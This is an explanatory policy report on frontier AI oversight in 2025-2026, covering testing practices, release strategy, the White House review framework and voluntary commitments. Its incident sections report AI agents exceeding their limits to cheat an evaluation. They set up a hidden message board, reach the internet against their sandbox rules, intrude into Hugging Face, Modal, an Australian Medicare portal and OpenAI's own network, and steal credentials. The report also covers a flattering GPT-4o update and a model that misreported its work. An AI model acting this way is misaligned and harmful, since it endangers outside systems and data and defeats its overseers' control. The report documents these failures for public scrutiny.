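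Some people who make this charge have worked in the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told *Time* in January 2023 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and compared some AI developers to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

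Alex Pascal, the Harvard advocate of binding rules, makes the point about consent. Rugaber and colleagues quote him on developers making unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the same reporters that hacking incidents like those of the summer would have greater consequences as models improved.

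The incentive game explains why even a careful company might rush. These critics also blame the companies' habits and culture, so they need evidence of what the companies have done.

### Reports of shortened testing

The early evidence concerns OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team told the paper that a week had been enough to finish the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

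In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released five days after the article, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

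Both articles relied largely on unnamed people. Time is also a crude measure of a test's quality, since a program can now run in hours tests that used to take weeks. But a one-week test will miss a danger that takes two months to find, and a company that finds a problem on the sixth day has little time to fix it. Neither newspaper described any harm from the haste.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out a harmful update to GPT-4o. It made the model flatter users, and the company later acknowledged that it had fuelled people's anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial had liked it, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. More time might not have helped, because the company already had a warning and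 gave it too little weight.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known failure of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when the company was training several research models. Agents ran in sandboxes, and many were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. But they could install software through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages and had its own internet connection.

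On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found notes like this and used them to collaborate, so Artifactory became a message board. Two weeks later an agent worked out how to make Artifactory send requests to the internet on its behalf.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who later needed to know did not learn the significance of these findings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity took Artifactory down completely. The security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the message board, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By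 8 July the agents had a new board and internet access again.

They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents capture flags by breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck began looking for the answers on other people's computers:

- On 9 July an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service.
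- On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online, and shared them with the others.
- On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's production servers.
- On 12 July they spread through several groups of servers and collected credentials for databases, code and cloud services.
- On 13 July Hugging Face cut off their access. From then until 19 July, agents worked their way into OpenAI's own internal network.

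By the end, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

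The agents' written reasoning suggests that some of them recognised the problem. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, then treated the post as permission. A few refused to take part, and one wrote that what it saw on the board was "clearly unethical". The effort was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the correct flags, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would check how they had got them.

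Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, likewise told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue. They seem to be right, but this made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which had to contain the intrusion either way.

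Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. On 16 July it announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent and had gone to the police, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents, which by then had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had been able to read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day, ten weeks after the first note on the message board.

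Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis in August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the missed warnings of May and June were outside their remit. The public knows about those warnings mainly from OpenAI, though the company described them in some detail.

The incident supports part of the critique. OpenAI had not rushed this model to market, but it patched the visible fault in Artifactory and carried on before it understood what the agents had been doing. It also ran its own evaluations without the protections it gave its customers, which would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut a model's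 tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold in some cases.

### The Medicare breach

Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody had noticed. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was training the agent's model, which was internal and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products.

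OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

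Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails released by the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

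OpenAI warned Australia 83 days after the breach, and had known about it for at least the last 29 of them. During those weeks it also launched GPT-6 Astra. The first part of the delay is easier to excuse, since it is hard to find one bad run among billions. But once OpenAI knew, sending an email would have been easy, and a public inbox was a poor choice for telling a government that an AI agent had got into its systems.

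Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. OpenAI apologised six days later and acknowledged that it should have told the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). In October it admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

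OpenAI had been much quicker in July, when it made a public statement two days after the alert. But Hugging Face had already announced that attack and involved the police. In the Medicare case, no victim knew there was an incident to ask about. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they give reason to doubt that outsiders hear promptly about incidents that only the company can see.

### What a check before release can prevent

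Critics often cite all of these events as evidence for the same complaint, but the events happened at different stages, and testing the models before release would not have prevented most of them.

| Source of harm | Example | Would a check before release help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty release | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Yes, if the company acts on the result |
| Internal deployment | The Medicare breach, June 2026 | Rarely, because the company is already running the model |
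| Testing errors | The Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | No, and the check can itself go wrong |

The Medicare breach counts as internal deployment if the term includes training, and it reasonably should when the agent being trained can reach live government websites. OpenAI had no plans to release the research models behind the Hugging Face incident, so a rule requiring every model to pass a government test before launch would not have applied to them.

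The unpublished August framework might do a little to address companies' internal use of unreleased models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies would have to keep a submitted model in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access to it during the 30-day review. But companies submit models when they are nearly ready to launch, and by then their staff may have been using them for months.

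Errors in safety tests complicate the case for more testing. Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Irregular, an outside evaluator, had mistakenly given the model internet access when setting up the test. Irregular said the same kind of error caused the incidents that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. UK AISI also had an incident that summer. Each additional evaluation of hacking ability creates another chance for such a mistake, particularly when testers have switched off the safeguards, as they often need to.

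Remedies for errors in internal deployment and testing include better-isolated sandboxes, live monitoring and prompt reporting to anyone affected. A company needs these in place from the start of training.

### The case for gradual release

The companies mainly reply that releasing a model is part of making it safe. OpenAI, which calls its approach iterative deployment, argued in April 2023 that no amount of laboratory testing could predict all the ways people would use or abuse a system, and that "learning from real-world use is a critical component" of safety.

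This is plausible because some faults are too rare for testing to find reliably. If a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations, a laboratory that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Once the model is public, the fault will appear about ten times in the first million conversations, which a popular product can reach within hours. If the company starts with a small group of users and watches closely, it can find and repair the fault before most people have access.

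OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in roughly this way. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that the model went first to customers in a programme called Daybreak and would reach a select group before becoming broadly available. But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available in two of OpenAI's products and to outside developers on the same day, 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

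The 2025 GPT-4o update offers evidence for both sides. Ordinary use exposed the model's flattery of users within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model was closed. But the company had released it to everyone, so a very large number of people had already used the faulty version.

How well the defence works depends on the harm. If the one-in-100,000 fault is a rude answer, ten users will be annoyed and the company will learn something useful. But even one working recipe for a nerve agent is too many, and the person who receives it is unlikely to report it. Gradual release also depends on the company being able to withdraw the model, so it doesn't work for models with open weights. It is a good method for finding faults that are common enough to notice and mild enough to survive, and probably better than longer laboratory testing, but the critics are mostly worried about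 faults that are rare or severe.

### Whether companies hold back

The companies also reply that they do slow down when they find a problem. In 2026 there was some evidence for this.

In August OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. The company stopped one kind of training on models meant for release, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

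OpenAI's decision later that month is better evidence of restraint. On 28 September it cancelled the planned October launch of an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Zeff (2026) reported for the *Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It did so because its own researchers had found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more often pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The previous week the company had also paused training of its most advanced models, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

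OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1, a finished product, after internal tests found a fault and researchers objected. If the strict version of the critique were correct, the company would have released the model and repaired it afterwards. The fault was also of the kind that had mattered in the summer's incidents, so OpenAI seems to have learned something from them.

The decision probably did OpenAI's business little harm, though. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. By OpenAI's figures, it beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to look careful. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face breach, Australia had just revealed the Medicare breach, and OpenAI's president was due at the White House the next day. It's hard to say whether the company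 would have done the same in a quiet month with a rival about to launch.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in development, before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the aim was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making its successors more capable.

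Delaying pretraining could reduce the risk from internal deployment, which holding back a release does not. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The effect is probably this small because so much other work continues at Anthropic and its competitors. The group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), calls Anthropic's plans a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

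The 14-day wait may matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If only Anthropic waited, the delay would presumably be even shorter.

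Nobody can yet check these forecasts, and the AI Futures Project wants a full pause, so it has no reason to exaggerate the benefits of a partial one. A delay can also do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness like the ones that let OpenAI's agents get out, it will have prevented harm even if those capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But that benefit would depend on work inside the company that outsiders cannot see.

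Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the AI industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he concluded that Amodei was offering only a small reduction in speed, to 85 kilometres an hour.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has volunteered. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

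In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

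## The objection that voluntary review is unofficial licensing

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government to help slow AI development. Other critics think the government already has too much power over when companies release their models. They see a review that no company dares to refuse as a licence without the legal safeguards of formal licensing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this complaint in August 2026 about the framework that followed the June order. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), he predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had used similar words in June. He argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody,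 including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes almost the opposite view, treating the June order as proof that the administration had little interest in regulating AI. The order's text supports this reading, since companies can refuse everything in it. Thierer and Ball worried more about how officials behaved in practice.

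### The drafting of the June order

Fear of licensing nearly stopped the order. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying there.

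David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as Trump's AI and crypto czar, phoned the president that morning. Earlier in the week, Sacks had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the order. But according to a Politico story cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he told Trump that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and slow releases. He also feared that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

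Musk and Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the plan. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and Trump may not have needed much persuading. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation".

The fear of licensing had some basis. A week earlier Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested that the government would review AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Meanwhile the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the tests.

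The order that Trump signed on 2 June partly addressed the complaint about delay by cutting the review period from 90 days to 30. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, so officials might have had to run several 90-day reviews at once.

Shortening the review did less to address the complaint that it was a disguised licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein had seen a leaked draft of the May version, which was already voluntary and contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. If Sacks thought officials would ignore that clause, a shorter review would not have reassured him much.

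### How officials can put pressure on a company

A law-firm analysis on Mondaq advised companies that taking part might prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because staying out could damage a company's reputation and expose it to scrutiny on national security grounds. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote more bluntly that companies with relevant models would take part "if you know what is good for you".

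A company that skips the review risks its reputation. If a criminal later uses its model to shut down a hospital, customers, journalists and the hospital's lawyers will ask why the company turned down a free test by government experts. This risk gives companies a reason to take part even if no official threatens them, and it is hard to call that coercion.

Public contracts give officials a more direct way to apply pressure. The Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic since February 2026 and has tried in court to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* connects the dispute to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms for supplying AI for classified systems. Although the dispute was not about testing, any company deciding whether to refuse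 a government request would have noticed it.

Officials could also use a review to ask for things unrelated to safety. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. Its example is China, where a light registration scheme for algorithms turned into licensing after regulators began withholding approval from models whose politics they disliked. The comparison is loose, because American companies can challenge their government in court much more effectively than Chinese companies can.

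In the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE)'s *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), ICLE's Kristian Stout praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but thought a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later". Officials might, for instance, use it to pressure developers over lawful content. Stout had in mind the precedent of American export controls on encryption in the 1990s.

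### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI

There is no publicly known case of the US government punishing a company for refusing to let it test a model. The closest case involves a company that refused to delay a release.

The government had been controlling access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, since the spring. Kahn cites press reports that the White House stopped the company from giving more firms access to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in UK AISI's tests, but the government did not apply the same scrutiny to its rollout. Critics call the system arbitrary because of unequal treatment like this.

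On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive banned access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had first "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models". The government was apparently reacting to a jailbreak that could have given unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

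Anthropic therefore suffered serious consequences after turning down a supposedly optional request. It is harder to say that the refusal caused them, because the government also had a security reason to act and an existing quarrel with the company. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the episode, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

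Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a similar request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes an Axios source as saying that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. By 8 July the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios.

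For those 12 days or so, OpenAI had something very close to a licence application pending. In *Fables*, longerramblings calls the export controls on Anthropic far more heavy-handed than the arrangement OpenAI had entered voluntarily. They were, but OpenAI chose that arrangement two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced its choice.

Both episodes took place before the August framework existed, and the Commerce Department's power over exports does not depend on a voluntary review, so stopping the June order would not necessarily have prevented licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would set terms case by case, through back channels, which describes June fairly well. Their argument doesn't answer Thierer, though, because a settled process gives little protection against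 arbitrary decisions if nobody can read it.

### The secrecy of the August framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and briefed selected companies three days later. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not intend to publish the document (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The June order classifies the process for measuring hacking ability, but it neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest of the framework.

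Even the companies that attended may not have learned which models would qualify. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the reported conditions. It was also unclear who the "trusted partners" with early access would be, or whether they could include allied governments.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework. R Street and Americans for Prosperity, which generally oppose regulation, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), as did consumer groups such as Public Citizen. The signatories wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality.

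The White House had still not published the framework the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a nonprofit, Protect Democracy, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but the subtitle of *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) was "Very partly". The government later declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

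The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The government has good reasons to classify the benchmarks. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the attacks that most worry the government would interest its enemies. But these reasons don't apply to the basic terms of the review, such as which models qualify, who sees the results and how a company can dispute them. The government could publish those terms and still keep the benchmarks secret.

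### Smaller and open-weight developers

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the administration's discussions. Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent supporter of open-source AI, attended the August briefing, so open-weight developers had at least one ally there. But a small company that was not invited has to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to submit a model, and it may not take part.

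A company that stays out could lose customers. If a bank has to choose between a closed model that the government has reviewed and an open-weight model that it hasn't, the bank's risk managers will probably prefer the reviewed one, even if the other is just as safe. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models at all. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench their models and let them capture the regulator.

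Large companies can also cope more easily with a review. They can spare engineers to answer officials' questions, and they still earn income from older models while a new one waits. A start-up with a single product may run out of money. Stout expects a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate".

An open-weight developer excluded from the framework can launch whenever it likes, which should help it catch up with companies that wait 30 days. The known restrictions of 2026 applied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. So the claim that the system favours big companies is still mostly a prediction. It would be more convincing if buyers began to demand government-reviewed models, or if officials extended the review to companies that had no part in designing it.

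### CAISSI and the White House

A licensing system depends on people trusting the testers, and the American testing centre's independence has become doubtful. In June the administration told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI and UK AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But in November, three months after officials had completed the framework, the Associated Press found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

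*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites two former government officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

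A White House official gave coordination problems as a reason for the move, which is believable given how many agencies had fought over the June order. Other defenders argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs the money, because its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It also lacks a permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

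Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down findings to please the industry. People who see the review as a licence worry about the opposite, that an administration could exaggerate a finding to hold back a company it dislikes. Neither report describes a case of either. The commerce secretary is also a political appointee, so the centre was never fully insulated from the president. But while the centre publishes so little, outsiders have no good way to check whether a decision followed from the tests.

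### Opposite conclusions from the same complaint

Many supporters of binding rules agree with Thierer about the problem. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, uses the same name for the system as he does. It points out that under secret rules, an administration could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

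As a remedy, it proposes that Congress pass a law giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These limits would apply whichever legal power officials used, so they would have covered the export controls on Anthropic.

Others on this side stress different benefits of a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how the rules define a violation. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI and the public to be able to see and question the agency's work. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complains that rules made by executive order have changed repeatedly since 2023 "simply by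 the stroke of a pen".

Some would go further and compel companies to take part. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that Congress should make federal review mandatory. An analysis in Just Security identified the lack of a mandate as the order's main flaw. Sacks had warned Trump in May about mandatory review.

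A statute could both limit officials' power and expand it, and the two sides disagree about which effect would be larger. With a published standard, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to fix and could have challenged the decision in court. But a law that let officials block unsafe models would also make blocking a normal part of their job, and it would apply to companies that can now ignore the review. People who trust courts to correct mistakes will tend to prefer the statute. Those who expect most reviews to be unnecessary will want the government to have less power, whether or not a statute grants it.

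## Whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces

Critics of unofficial licensing think refusing a government request is too risky for AI companies, while advocates of binding rules expect companies to break a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. Researchers have scored the companies on what they promised the White House in 2023 and examined the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul in 2024. Economists have also compared some companies in other industries that made similar promises decades ago with companies that promised nothing.

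### The White House commitments

In August 2025 Wang and colleagues published scores for all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. Each of their 30 indicators takes its wording from one of the eight commitments. The three indicators for red-teaming, for example, are whether a company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House's list. The researchers based the scores on documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

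The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (both 67). These six were the only ones of the 16 companies in the Frontier Model Forum, and the other ten averaged about 41 per cent. Apple scored lowest with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

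OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, which makes 83.3 per cent. Its points came from these commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 4 | 92% |
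| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |

OpenAI lost a point on security because the researchers found no published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. It lost two on public reporting for not describing its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. The researchers also found too little evidence that its trust and safety team had the resources or authority to do its job. The last point was for helping citizens understand AI, and no company earned it.

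A company that lost a point may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with an excellent programme for catching spies among its staff has good reason not to disclose it. The low average for model weights is therefore hard to interpret. It is also uncertain, because Palantir scores zero for this commitment in the study's text but full marks in its tables. The average is 17 per cent using the score in the text and 23 per cent using the score in the tables.

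Some points were easy to earn. Half the companies made no models that produced sound or images, so they got full marks for watermarking without doing anything. All 16 got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the American institute. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

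For government testing, the most informative indicator is whether a company shared information with the government beyond what it told the public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through the access agreements they signed with the American institute in August 2024. Seventeen months after the first companies made their pledge, the other 14 had published no evidence of sharing such information, though they may have done so privately. On the public record, officials learned much more through the two agreements with a named testing body than through the general promise to share information.

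The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies advertise that anyway. To measure the pledge's effect, the researchers would have needed to compare the signers with similar companies that hadn't signed, but nearly every leading American developer had signed.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either has published a safety framework or hasn't. Four more companies joined the original 16 after the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung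 had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

Ten of the original 16 signatories had kept their promise, as had two of the four that signed later. This is better than one might expect for a promise with no penalty, and the 12 include all the leading American developers that signed. But several of the companies that had not kept it make capable models that anyone can download. The total was still 12 in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline.

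A company can publish a framework and still commit to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all 12 frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who is responsible. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Companies scored higher for saying they "will" do something than for saying they "may consider" it.

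The scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 per cent and a median of 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company was likely to meet, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. So most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting promises that competitors had already made.

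The companies did best on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent. The largest gaps were elsewhere:

- No company had a proper process for discovering kinds of risk that it wasn't already looking for. Nine scored zero on this.
- All of them scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" without saying what would count.
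- Plans for preventing a loss of control were mostly descriptions of research still to be done.
- Seven companies did not mention any internal audit of how they manage AI risk.

None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Under these frameworks, a company could invite evaluators to test its models and then object to their report without breaking a promise.

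These scores rate written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, so readers may want to discount that result.

### Rewriting the promise

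A company can change a promise it finds inconvenient. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, which xAI published the following month, no longer included them. Because the thresholds were only in a draft, xAI had arguably not broken a promise. The final version also weakened a commitment to let outside teams test xAI's safeguards, saying only that the company "may" share fuller versions of its publications with them.

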